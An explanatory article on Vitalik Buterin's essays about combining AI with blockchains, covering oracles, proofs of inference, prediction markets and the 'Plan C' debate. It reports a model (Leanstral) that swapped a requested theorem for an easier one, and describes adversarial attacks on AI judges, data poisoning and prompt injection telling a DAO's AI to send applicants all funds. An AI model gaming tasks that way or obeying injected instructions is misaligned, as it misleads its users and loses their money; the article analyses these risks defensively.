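# Vitalik Buterin's essays on combining crypto and AI

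## Four roles for AI in a blockchain application

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who proposed the Ethereum blockchain in 2013, when he was 19, and launched it with several co-founders in 2015. His readership extends well beyond cryptocurrency. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, recommended him to Fortune readers as a thinker for the whole technology industry. He came to AI through a general view about technology. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead to them, so people have to choose a direction.

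Since January 2024 he has applied that view to the narrower question of which combinations of AI, blockchains and cryptography (the mathematics of codes, signatures and proofs) can work, and which are dangerous. His recurring answer is to keep the rules simple and open and let many AIs compete under them, so that nobody has to trust any single AI. He was still making a similar argument in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). In a reply to the writer Scott Alexander, he challenged a plan under which one supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead in AI.

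### A contract that pays a freelancer

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep, so that no party can alter it alone. Ethereum's ledger also contains smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money by fixed rules.

Suppose a company hires a freelancer to translate a manual for $500, and neither knows the other. The company sends $500 in digital currency to a smart contract that pays the freelancer if the work is acceptable and otherwise returns the money. The company then cannot simply take the money back, and the freelancer does not have to rely on the company's promise.

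A smart contract can check a date or a digital signature, but it can't tell whether a translation is "acceptable" because it has no access to anything outside the ledger. An oracle is any source that supplies a smart contract with a fact about the outside world. The company could serve as the oracle, but then it could reject good work and keep its $500.

So the two sides might agree on a more elaborate arrangement, in which the company has a week to object. If it does, each side puts down a $50 deposit, the contract picks three jurors at random from a pool, and the side that loses the vote forfeits its deposit to the jurors. This arrangement is a mechanism, a set of rules that turns the actions of self-interested participants into an outcome such as a price, a ruling or a payment. Buterin also calls a mechanism a "game", and his names for the roles of AI come from that word. The client could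 also be a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), a group that makes decisions and spends money through smart contracts and member votes.

### The map of January 2024

Buterin began "The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications" (January 2024) by admitting that he had long had little to say about combining the two. People often asked him where crypto and AI meet, and it was easy to answer that they complement each other in general ways, since AI is opaque while crypto is transparent, or AI concentrates power while crypto spreads it. When they pressed him for specific applications, he could name only a few. By 2024 he thought this was changing, because large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, had become much more powerful, and cryptographers had developed practical ways to prove that a computation ran correctly and to compute on data that stays secret.

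He also described a tension between the two fields. Openness makes a cryptographic system secure, because experts around the world can search a published design for flaws and only a short key has to stay secret. An AI model has no such key, and anyone with a copy can privately try thousands of inputs until one produces the wrong answer they want. Publishing a model therefore lets honest users inspect it but also makes it easier to attack.

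With that in mind he sorted the possible applications into four roles and rated each one.

Buterin gave his best rating, "highest viability", to AI as a player in the game. In this role, some participants in an existing mechanism are AIs. One bot might do the translation while a dozen others bet small sums on whether the jurors would accept it. A bot that bets wrongly loses its owner's money to the bots that bet correctly, and only the owner has to trust it. The role already had a track record, since trading bots had been profiting from price differences on blockchain exchanges for most of a decade. But the arrangement's safety depends on variety among the players. If all twelve betting bots run the same model, they can all make the same mistake, leaving none to profit from correcting it.

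An AI can also work as an interface to the game, a role he considered to have high potential but also risks. The freelancer's wallet, the software that holds her keys and signs her transactions, might include an assistant that reads the contract before she accepts the job. It could warn her that one clause lets the company withdraw the $500 at any moment. If the assistant misses the clause, she may work for nothing. A swindler can also run the assistant and reword the clause until the warning disappears, and that wording could then deceive everyone who uses the same assistant.

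His advice about AI as the rules of the game was to "tread very carefully". In this version the contract replaces the three jurors with a model that reads the manual and returns a yes or a no. That would be quick and cheap. But both sides have to trust the model, including whichever side did not choose it, and its answer moves the money directly. No competitor gains by catching its errors. The freelancer might even skip the translation and look for a text that the model will accept. The tension over openness is at its worst here, because both parties have good reason to want to inspect the model, but being able to inspect it would also let them practise against it.

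Buterin called the last role, AI as the objective of the game, "longer-term but intriguing". Here the mechanism exists to produce an AI. Thousands of freelancers and clients might contribute old translations and the rulings on them to train a shared model for judging translations. A DAO might pay for the contributions that most improve the model, while cryptography keeps the data and the model secret. The appeal is a useful AI that no single company owns, possibly with built-in limits on misuse. But this role requires trust from more people than any other, because contributors must trust the payment rules to reward good data and everyone who later uses the model must trust the result. Someone who slips bad data into the training set could distort every ruling the model gives.

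These ratings depend on who has to trust the AI and who bears the losses from its errors, and very little on how capable it is. A better model will make fewer mistakes in any role, but a judge's mistakes will still harm people who may never have agreed to use it, while a player's mistakes lose its owner's stake. Progress in AI since 2024 therefore does not by itself overturn the ranking.

The boundaries between the four roles are not entirely firm. The bots that bet on the jurors' verdict are players as long as jurors might vote, but they in effect become the rules if the contract starts to pay out according to the betting odds and never calls a jury.

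### The post of February 2026

In a long post on X on 9 February 2026, Buterin returned to the ideas of his 2024 essay in response to a suggestion that he "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He took the suggestion as a compliment but rejected its premise. According to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he argued that the phrase implies doing something that somebody else would do two months later anyway, where the main difference is who ends up on top. HODL FM, a crypto news site, quoted him as writing that his own aim was "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration".

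Buterin set two conditions for a good direction. People should keep their freedom and power, which they could lose to AIs or to other people who use AI to entrench themselves. The world should also avoid catastrophe, whether from a superintelligent AI escaping control or from attack becoming much easier than defence.

Much of the programme that follows expands the interface role. Buterin wants people to run language models on their own hardware. When they need a larger model on someone else's server, he wants them to be able to pay for each request with a zero-knowledge proof, a short proof that a computation was done correctly, which can keep the computation's inputs secret. The provider would learn that a customer had paid but couldn't link one request to the next.

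He also wants the local model to do checking that people never do. The cypherpunks, a movement that has promoted cryptography as a defence of personal freedom since the 1990s, had the motto "don't trust; verify". Erdscribe reports Buterin's view that this was never practical, because nobody was going to read all the code they depend on. A local model could read that code for them, propose a transaction, compare what a website displays with what the transaction would really do, audit the smart contract behind it, and explain proofs that other people have supplied. The freelancer's own assistant could read the $500 contract itself instead of relying on what the company's website says about it. The plan is weak if one model both proposes a transaction and checks it, because a single blind spot can let an error through both steps.

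The player role also grows into an economy of agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Agents would hire each other, put down security deposits, build reputations and take disputes to smart contracts. Buterin wants this economy as a way to coordinate AIs with different owners, which need some means of paying each other and holding each other to account. AIs that belong to one company can coordinate internally, and he expects that arrangement to win if no such economy exists.

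His remaining direction concerns markets and collective decisions. Prediction markets and new voting systems have looked promising in theory for years but have needed more attention than people could give, and language models might now supply it. None of the four directions, as Erdscribe lists them, has a contract let a single model make its decision, so the role Buterin was most wary of in 2024 is not a separate category in 2026.

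He qualified the idea of an agent economy within ten days. On 19 February, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he responded to a developer's post about an AI agent by objecting to any lengthening of the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs. He wrote that lengthening it currently leads to slop instead of solutions to people's problems. A chain of bots that hire bots can easily lengthen this distance. If the company's agent hires an agent that hires a translation agent, weeks may pass before anyone reads the manual.

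### Proofs that an AI writes and a computer checks

"A shallow dive into formal verification" (Buterin, May 2026) describes a use of AI that fits none of the four roles. It explains how to write mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step, and language models can now do the tedious part of this work. The essay's first example is a proof that every third number is even in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), where each number is the sum of the two before it. The pattern odd, odd, even must repeat, because odd plus odd is even, and odd plus even, in either order, is odd. This argument convinces a person, but Lean, a programming language for proofs, needs it in a much more pedantic form. That tedium kept formal verification a niche subject for nearly 60 years.

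Programs are mathematical objects as well, so it is possible to prove theorems about them. Take the freelancer's contract. Call the original deposit D, the amount paid to the freelancer so far F, the amount returned to the company C, and the amount still in the contract B. Two useful theorems would be that, after any possible series of transactions:

- F + C + B = D, so no money leaks out to a third party;
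- F × C = 0, so the contract never pays both sides.

With a checked proof of these statements, the freelancer can ignore the code. She only has to read the two lines and decide whether they describe what she wants.

The method is most useful when the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. Buterin's example is STARKs, short cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. The software is very complicated, but its central guarantee fits in a sentence. Given a STARK for the claim that program P turns input x into output y, either P(x) = y or somebody has broken the underlying hash function. He also describes evm-asm, a project to rewrite in assembly language the engine that runs Ethereum's smart contracts. Assembly code is very fast but almost unreadable, so the developers keep a second version that is slow and clear, and aim to prove that the two always behave identically.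 Yoichi Hirai, whom Buterin thanks for reviewing the essay, calls this way of working the final form of software development. A post under that title on the blog of the security firm zkSecurity describes a developer who approves new Lean proofs by phone from a café in Portugal and reports 200 to 600 code changes a day.

This use is the safest in terms of trust, because almost nobody has to trust the AI. If the model writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it. The remaining risk is that the model proves the wrong statement. When Buterin used a small model called Leanstral, it replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. He therefore advises reading the final statement, even if one reads nothing else.

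Buterin acknowledges that formal verification has limits. He describes bugs found in formally verified software, including a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that printed the instruction "and" instead of "nand". In these cases, the developers had either verified only part of the system or forgotten to state a property that mattered. A proof also can't check a program against what people actually want, because nobody can write human intentions down in full. To address this, he proposes stating the intention in several different ways and having the computer check that they all agree.

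Specialists writing later in 2026 emphasized the same point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had an AI model formalize a piece of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, but still feels little confidence on hearing that someone has formally verified a system.

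More broadly, Buterin hopes that defenders will come out ahead of attackers. AI helps both sides find bugs, and a bug in a smart contract can let a thief take everything in it, with no way to get the money back. Buterin considers this a severe but temporary problem. He expects software to divide into a small "secure core" and a mass of less reliable programs around it that have few permissions. The core would include operating systems and Ethereum, and people would verify it as thoroughly as they can. The support he cites for this forecast is indirect. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also expects defenders to win, but Buterin acknowledges that its post on the subject never mentions formal verification.

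In the freelancer example, a verified core would guarantee that the $500 can go only to one of the two parties. It could not establish that the translation is acceptable, so the contract still needs an oracle for that.

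## Why an AI inside the rules can be attacked, and what cryptography can fix

Buterin's caution about AI as the rules of the game follows from the tension over openness. Laid out as premises, his argument of January 2024 goes like this:

1. When a contract pays out according to an AI's answer, the AI is either closed, so that only its operator can examine it, or open, so that anyone can download it.
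2. If it is closed, the parties cannot check how it works. They have to trust the operator, as they would with any centralized service.
3. If it is open, an attacker can run a private copy and search for an input that produces the answer they want.
4. An input that fools the copy also fools the original.

The parties therefore have to trust somebody or accept an AI judge that an attacker may already have learned to fool. This argument assumes that every model has some input that fools it, and Buterin thinks all current models do. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such inputs and of defences against them.

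### Practising on a copy

The problem arises even when the AI only gives advice. Some wallets in 2024 warned users about known scams, and Buterin expected language models to do this better, for instance by flagging that a token called BITCOIN priced at $0.045 isn't bitcoin. He thought making an AI the whole interface was too risky, but that using one to supplement an ordinary wallet was quite viable.

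A swindler who runs the same assistant can still test contracts on it until one passes. Suppose the assistant catches 99.9% of dishonest contracts. That is good protection against somebody who writes one contract and sends it out. But if each version of a contract has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance of finding at least one that works is 63% after 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and over 99% after 5,000. The assistant's accuracy on ordinary contracts is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects people from this attack.

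An AI judge is a more valuable target because many contracts can share it. If 2,000 contracts worth $500 each use the same judge, $1 million depends on one model, and an attacker has reason to put a lot of effort into finding its weak spot. Buterin's examples were a prediction market and a stablecoin (a digital currency designed to keep a steady value) that rely on an AI oracle, where a huge amount of money could vanish in an instant if someone fooled the oracle.

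### Hiding the model and proving that it ran

A cryptographer would naturally reply that a model can be both secret and checkable. The operator first publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of those numbers changes. When a dispute arises, the operator runs the model on the manual and the translation, then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that fingerprint answered "yes" to those inputs. The smart contract checks the proof and releases the $500. The operator can't secretly switch models, and the freelancer has no copy to practise attacks on.

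Operators do have reasons to switch. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company could save money without its customers noticing, such as running a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or cutting off part of a long input.

Buterin normally favours this kind of solution, but he saw two problems with using it for AI. One was the amount of computation it requires. In 2024 an ordinary computer could check an Ethereum block in a few hundred milliseconds, but generating a proof that the block was correct could take hours. AI requires a lot of computation even without proofs.

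AI does have one advantage over most software, because most of its work is matrix multiplication, which takes much less computation to check than to do. Multiplying two N × N grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes N³ multiplications. To test whether A × B = C, a checker can pick a random list of N numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 3N² multiplications. For N = 4,096, that is about 1,400 times fewer.

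If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their true product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (2, 3), both sides of the comparison equal (104, 236). If a cheat changes the 50 to 51, the side computed from C becomes (104, 239) and the check fails. With large random numbers in r, a cheat who doesn't know r in advance has almost no chance of passing. Proof systems use a more elaborate form of this idea. Buterin cited a 2013 protocol that proves matrix multiplications with less than 4 times overhead.

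The shortcut works because matrix multiplication is linear, so mixing the numbers before multiplying gives the same result as mixing them afterwards. But between the multiplications, a model applies non-linear steps such as max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. The order matters for these steps, since max(−1, 0) + max(1, 0) is 1 but max(−1 + 1, 0) is 0. The prover therefore has to account for each number separately. Proof systems also work with additions and multiplications and can't directly test whether a number is negative, so one simple machine instruction becomes dozens of small checks or a table lookup. Buterin wrote that because of these steps, the best systems of 2024 had an overhead of around 200 times.

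Non-linear steps are still the bottleneck. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving that a language model was trained as claimed. For inputs of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), softmax, a non-linear step that turns a model's internal scores into proportions, took 56–64% of the proving time.

### What a proof costs in 2026

Total proving time has fallen, though. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Later that month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a prover that runs on a single graphics card.

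| System | Model | Cost of proving | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per run | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) | 71–93 times the time needed to read the input | About 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41–50 times the normal computing time | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | No |

The figure for FlashProve's overhead comes from Song. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives nearly the same range, 70–95 times. These overheads are roughly a fifth to a half of Buterin's 200 times, but the comparison is loose because each has a different baseline.

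Whether an overhead of 40 or 90 times is acceptable depends on how often someone needs a proof. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A 16,384-token request, around 12,000 words, took 398 seconds, which would cost about 28 cents at the same rate. That is a small price for settling a $500 dispute, but a chatbot company that answers millions of questions a day could hardly pay it each time. So the cost objection has weakened most for rare and valuable decisions, the kind an AI judge would make.

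Proofs of 19 MB or more are far too big for an Ethereum transaction, and Solberg has built only parts of a second layer that would compress Sable's proofs. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve avoids this leak, but it handles only 1,024 tokens at once, much less than the length of a manual. By default it certifies a single token of output, which is enough for a "yes" or a "no".

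Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and doesn't always agree with the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token 86.3% of the time. Song considers this a fundamental flaw, because companies serve the original but would be proving a different model. It matters less for a judge, because the company and the freelancer can agree in advance to use the whole-number version. Song's alternative is to check random samples of the original's computation, but its default settings tolerate faults in just under half of the work or of the output tokens. That might be acceptable for a long essay, but every token of a one-word ruling has to be right. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is far faster, taking only milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's weights, and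 a judge's weights have to stay secret.

Even with a perfect proof, the operator still has a copy of the model. An operator who wants to win disputes can practise attacks on that copy, or sell it to someone else who wants to win them. Buterin's full plan therefore hides the model from everybody by using multi-party computation (MPC), in which several computers work out a result together without any of them seeing all the data.

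For example, a secret weight of 7 can be split into three pieces, 12, −9 and 4, each held by a different server. To multiply the weight by a public input of 5, each server multiplies its own piece. The results, 60, −45 and 20, add up to 35, and no server has learned the weight. But if each server applies max(x, 0) to its piece, the results add up to 16 instead of 7. The servers therefore have to exchange messages at every non-linear step, and later layers are harder still because their inputs are also secret. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows computing on data without decrypting it, has a similar weakness, because additions are easy but multiplications are hard. The table shows the overhead of proofs alone, and Buterin warned in 2024 that the overhead of MPC can be even higher.

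### Attacks on a model that nobody can see

Buterin also objects that an attacker who can only query a hidden model can use its answers to build an imitation, then practise attacks on the imitation. Inputs that fool one model often fool another that does the same job, even if they have different designs and training data. This problem would remain even if the cryptography added no computing overhead.

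His first remedy is to restrict who can query the model and how often. Suppose each failed attempt costs the attacker a $50 deposit. At the earlier success rate of 0.1%, one success takes 1,000 attempts on average and costs about $50,000. That is too much to spend on winning a $500 dispute, but it is worth spending if the same trick then works on $1 million of contracts. The limits therefore have to get stricter as more money depends on the model.

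Authenticating the inputs also helps. Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to confirm that each user is a distinct human, has its model accept only images signed by the camera in its scanning device. This doesn't stop every attack, because researchers have fooled biometric systems with patches and jewellery worn on the face. The method is also harder to apply to text. The freelancer has to be able to submit her own translation, and a signature can show that she sent it but not that she wrote it in good faith.

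The training data also needs protection, because an attacker who knows it can build an imitation without querying the model. But secrecy makes it easier to add bad data unnoticed, which researchers call poisoning. Buterin suggested that a DAO could decide who may contribute data, what evidence they must supply, and who may query the finished model. MPC would keep everything encrypted, from each contribution to the final answer.

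He called this plan "super-ambitious" and described three ways it could fail. The cryptography might add too much overhead to compete with companies that just ask users to trust them. There might be no good way to accept training data from the public while keeping poisoned data out. And the participants in the MPC might collude, which he said had happened repeatedly with bridges, the services that move assets between blockchains. Proofs have become more efficient since 2024, which reduces the overhead problem but doesn't address poisoning or collusion.

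Buterin was much more confident about a modest proposal for social media companies, which use AI to decide which posts people see. He thinks society already depends on the judgments of these ranking systems, even though they are unaccountable. A company could publish a proof that a model with a particular hash produced its rankings, and promise to release the model after, say, a year. Users could check the released model against the hash and test whether it was fair. By then the company would have replaced the model, so releasing it would be of limited help to anyone trying to game the rankings.

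Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, ran into the problems that this proposal addresses while helping SpaceXAI release the engine behind X's "For You" feed. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) warns that releasing the weights alone could lead to fraud and would not establish which system the company had released. The proposal's delay in releasing the weights reduces the risk of fraud, and a hash with proofs of the rankings establishes which model the company used. But users learn about a biased ranking up to a year late, and if the new model resembles the old one, manipulators can practise on the old one.

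### One AI that nobody owns

If all these techniques worked together, they could produce the kind of AI that Buterin described as the objective of the game, a single AI that many people rely on and whose contents nobody knows. He thought people who fear that a company's AI is biased or cheating them could trust this one more. He also thought it would have a natural kill switch, and that its operators could block queries from people who want to use it for harm.

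The kill switch follows from how the model is divided. Suppose ten organizations hold pieces of it, and any seven can run it together. Any four can then stop it by refusing to take part, but any seven can also secretly run it without limits. Requiring nine makes such collusion much harder, but it lets any two members shut the model down, whether out of concern for safety or to extract concessions from the rest.

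It is less clear whether hiding a model from everyone would help people who check AI for safety, though some of the techniques would. Tang points out that when outside auditors test a company's model, nobody else can confirm that they tested the system the public is using. A proof tied to a published hash could show that the two are the same. Anthropic suggests such proofs could also help verify whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

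This kind of secrecy seems to make it easier to confirm which model is running but harder to find out whether it is dangerous. Auditors have to try many unusual inputs and, ideally, examine how the model works inside. Query limits that hinder attackers will hinder auditors too. With an ordinary closed model, the company's own staff can at least investigate strange behaviour, but nobody could do that with this one. The DAO could give auditors extra access, but attackers would then have a reason to pose as auditors.

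### Instructions hidden in the input

Language models can also mistake text they are supposed to evaluate for instructions they are supposed to follow. Buterin discussed this weakness in September 2025. Richardson (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, reports that Buterin was responding to an experiment by Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch. Miyamura had found that attackers could access a user's private data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting chatbots to other services.

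Buterin warned that if a DAO uses an AI to hand out its money, applicants will put instructions to send them all the funds in as many places as they can. He called this arrangement "naive AI governance" and recommended an open market of competing models instead. Hiding the model's weights does little to prevent the attack, because applicants don't need them. A cryptographic proof wouldn't catch it either, since the model really did approve the payment.

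He was no less worried in 2026. In an April talk, he called AI a security and privacy nightmare by default. Sina's *Vitalik：AI 将成为新的 UI，区块链会最先面对它带来的安全挑战* (2026) covers a later talk, in which he predicted that AI would become the new user interface and that blockchains would be the first to face the security problems it creates. Blockchains are an obvious early target because stolen cryptocurrency is so hard to recover.

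### The argument over "Plan C"

By November 2026 Buterin was applying his distrust of single AIs to a much larger question, whether the most safety-conscious AI companies should race ahead of the others. Alexander (2026) had defended a version of this idea in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that companies and employees who consider their work dangerous should stop and tell the world why. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause in AI development. If the race continues, his fallback is Plan C, in which the leading safety-minded companies would agree on a pause among themselves, use their lead to make AI safe, and release the result just before less careful rivals caught up. They would wait that long so that very advanced AIs could help with the research. He admits that the plan is dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one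 if a global pause fails.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied to Alexander on 28 November, claiming only medium confidence in his views. His main objection used Alexander's own distinction from the 2010s between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Logical debate is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for everyone. Buterin considered racing for a lead symmetric too, since any group that believes it is the good guys can justify it in the same way.

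He also had practical doubts, which EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarizes. Nobody knows whether a powerful AI can be made safe, or whether the leader could keep control under pressure. If several laboratories followed the plan, each might see the others as the threat. People outside the leader's country would have no enforceable claim to a share of the benefits.

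Alexander answered that he too prefers bargaining, and that a mutual pause remains his first choice. He objects to demanding that the better side give up when bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and argues that the comparisons leave out the main problem, which is that the better side is building the same deadly thing. He compares that side to a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also rejects Alexander's case, but notes that the practical differences are smaller than they may seem.

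Much of this disagreement depends on how much safer the careful companies are. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p if they finish first and q if their rivals do, and that a global pause would prevent it. If the careful companies stop, the risk rises from p to q unless their example brings about a pause. Stopping therefore lowers the risk only if the chance of a pause is greater than 1 − p/q. With p at 10% and q at 50%, that chance would have to exceed 80%, which favours Alexander. With p at 40% and q still at 50%, it would only have to exceed 20%, and SURA looks much better. The calculation leaves out Buterin's worry about who would hold power after a successful Plan C.

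EconoTimes reports that Buterin's alternative includes a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights among jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control all of them. This is close to the hidden AI of his 2024 essay, but it relies on countries instead of servers and is likewise vulnerable if enough of them collude. He also wants cryptographic checks, cross-border oversight and widely distributed defensive tools.

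Buterin's sympathy for laboratories that publish their weights is harder to reconcile with his other views. According to EconoTimes, he argues that open models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. But once a laboratory has published a model, attackers can practise on it and nobody can shut it down.

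## Markets in which AIs supply the information

Fooling an AI in the player role, which Buterin rated highest, mainly hurts the AI's owner. The oldest example in crypto is the arbitrage bot. If a token costs $100 on one exchange and $101 on another, the bot buys on the first and sells on the second until the gap no longer covers its fees. Users of both exchanges then get roughly the same price, even if they don't know the bot exists.

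In his January 2024 essay, Buterin expected AIs to take on many more jobs of this kind. His example was AIOmen, a demonstration prediction market whose traders are AIs. A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens, so people can read the price as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 for rain on Friday costs 30 cents, the traders together put the chance of rain at about 30%. Someone who believes the chance is 50% expects to earn 20 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up.

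### Why small markets need cheap traders

Prediction markets attract many traders for big elections but usually few for small questions. In *From prediction markets to info finance* (November 2024), Buterin explained that it makes no sense for an expert to do a detailed analysis for a profit of a few hundred dollars. Most questions also attract too few naive traders for experts to win money from.

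A sponsor can make up for a lack of losing traders with a subsidy. The economist Robin Hanson invented a standard way to do this, using an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell and adjusts its price after each trade. Someone who moves the market's probability of an outcome from p to q earns b × ln(q/p) if that outcome happens, where b sets the size of the subsidy. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, so with a $50 subsidy, b is about 72. A trader who knows the true probability is 90% and moves the price there expects to earn about $27. If the next trader has better information and correctly moves the price from 90% to 95%, the expected profit is only about $1.20.

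Few people would research a question for $1.20. Buterin used the same $50 figure in January 2024, arguing that humans would ignore such a market but thousands of AIs would swarm over it, because they work for less than a dollar an hour. The reward for answering any one question well is tiny, but an AI that predicts well in general can earn it repeatedly, so building one could be worth millions. By November he thought even markets with "$10 of volume" might produce reasonably good information. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* reproduces that original wording.

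At that scale, people could use markets to answer questions that nobody would now think of betting on. Buterin's list included whether a website is a scam, whether the account messaging you really belongs to Elon Musk, whether a post breaks a social network's rules, and whether work submitted on an online marketplace is acceptable, which could not be determined by the freelancer's contract.

A prediction market needs an oracle to decide how its bets are settled. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) points out that the market is only as useful as its oracle, and that an oracle built on one language model inherits that model's errors and cannot correct them. Buterin proposed letting AIs argue over the answer and bringing in humans only when a dispute escalates. For example, one AI might bet $1 on the answer "acceptable", which stands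 if nobody objects within a day. A challenger has to bet $2, the first side can respond with $4, and so on. After ten doublings the stake is $1,024, and human jurors decide who gets the money. Participants who lie expect to lose eventually, so most disputes should stop early. But if all the AIs made the same mistake, nobody would challenge it and no human would see the case.

### Info finance

Buterin's November 2024 essay placed these markets in a broader category he called info finance, in which you start with a fact you want to know, then design a market to draw it out of the participants. Ordinary financial prices also contain information, but usually as a by-product. A company's share price reflects its sales, interest rates and the mood of investors, and these influences are hard to separate.

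Buterin describes info finance as a three-sided market. Bettors make predictions, readers read them, and the market produces a forecast that is a public good, which anyone can use without leaving less for others. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* quotes his summary of Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market, as a betting site for people who bet, but for those who only read the charts "it's a news site". The article also asks whether enough people want this news. Even if they do, they can read it without paying, so a useful forecast may have no sponsor.

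One of Buterin's examples was the 2024 US election, in which Polymarket gave Trump about a 60% chance when other sources were near 50%. Buterin didn't find this very impressive by itself. One election is weak evidence of which estimate was better, since Trump's victory was only 1.2 times as likely under Polymarket's estimate as under the others. Buterin was more impressed that at 3:40 a.m. Eastern time on election night, Polymarket put Trump's chance above 95% while many commentators were still encouraging their audiences to hope for good news for Harris.

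Buterin's preferred example came from Venezuela. After the July 2024 election he saw reports of protests and assumed they would fail, as such protests usually do. Then he noticed that people had bet over $100,000 in a prediction market where the price implied a 23% chance of Nicolás Maduro losing power. Maduro stayed in power, but the price had led Buterin to read about the opposition, which turned out to be unusually well organized. He advises using prediction market charts alongside the news and never trusting them completely. If everybody believed the charts and nobody dared to bet against them, anyone with enough money could set the price.

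### Decision markets and the argument over futarchy

Info finance can also help with choices. Suppose a company has to decide whether to spend its budget on a Spanish translation of its manual (A) or on advertising (B). M is next year's sales in thousands of dollars. Traders can buy three contracts:

| Contract | Price |
|---|---|
| Pays $1 if the company chooses A | $0.40 |
| Pays M dollars if it chooses A, otherwise zero | $48 |
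| Pays M dollars if it chooses B, otherwise zero | $66 |

The second contract is worth nothing 60% of the time, so its price must be divided by the chance of A. Traders therefore expect sales of 48 / 0.4 = 120 if the company chooses the translation and 66 / 0.6 = 110 if it chooses advertising. Under futarchy, Hanson's proposal for government, citizens would vote on how to measure success, and markets like these would determine the policies.

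The main objection is that 120 and 110 are forecasts of what will happen alongside each choice, which may differ from what the choice will cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the company has secretly won a large Spanish customer, and the company will pay for the translation only if it has. With the customer, sales would be 120 with a translation and 122 with advertising. Without the customer, they would be 108 and 110. The traders are then right to price translation at 120 and advertising at 110, but advertising would increase sales by 2 more than translation in either case.

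In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) argues that putting the market in charge of the decision doesn't solve this. In one thought experiment, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After a week of trading, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for B because if somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and traders will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the market closed, and traders bid B far above A.

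In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but thinks the problem is avoidable. The bias appears only when new information comes out after traders set a price and somebody uses that information to decide. The prices in Bailey's market were right at the close, when no more information was due. Hanson recommends announcing exactly when the decision will happen and letting insiders trade. In the company's case, an executive who knew about the Spanish customer would trade on that knowledge, and the prices would move to 120 for the translation and 122 for advertising. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market before each possible decision and include "wait" as an option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals the market would otherwise adopt. That should give good estimates of what happens without a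 policy, though he grants that estimates of what happens with it could still be inaccurate.

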